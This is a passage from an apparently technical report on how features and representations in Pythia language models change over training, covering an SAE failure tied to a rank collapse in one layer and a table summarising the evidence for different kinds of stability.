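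Measurements without an SAE confirm that the layer itself changed. As its effective rank collapsed, the average length of its activations rose from 62 at step 80,000 to 108 at the end, while the lengths in the other three measured layers fell. Of the remaining variance, 84 percent ended up in a subspace that the unembedding matrix uses. The collapse in rank can't fully explain the SAE's failure, because layer 11 of Pythia-410M has an even lower rank of 6 and its SAE still works.

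This single case doesn't show how common such collapses are. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) links the decline in performance of some small models late in training to their narrow hidden layers, and finds that the last layer's activations in small Pythia models concentrate in a few directions. But OPT-125M, a model of similar size, doesn't show this concentration strongly.

### Which kinds of stability have support

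"Stable" could refer to what features respond to, how representations lie relative to each other, where features point, or which features exist. The evidence gives a different date for each:

| What is stable | Best evidence | When | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Firing patterns of about 50 long-lived features in each of two Pythia models (Stecher and colleagues) | Step 1,000, or 0.7% of training | Most features at that step don't last |
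| Relative geometry | Nearest neighbours and spread of variance in Pythia-1.4B (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz) | About 4% for neighbours, 25% for spread | Small models settle much later, and one layer of Pythia-160M reorganizes after step 80,000 |
| Absolute direction | A few directions for verb agreement in Pythia-1B (*Learning to Read Out*) | Already in use at step 1,000 | Other feature directions keep turning after this |
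| Feature list | Fewer births in Pythia-160M (Stecher and colleagues) | Fastest turnover before step 1,000, with no clear end date | Perhaps more than half of the final features appear later |

The claim that representations stabilize early is best supported for the meaning of a few broad features and for the local arrangement of tokens. It is least supported for absolute direction, because CCA, CKA and neighbour overlap would give the same scores if the entire space had rotated.
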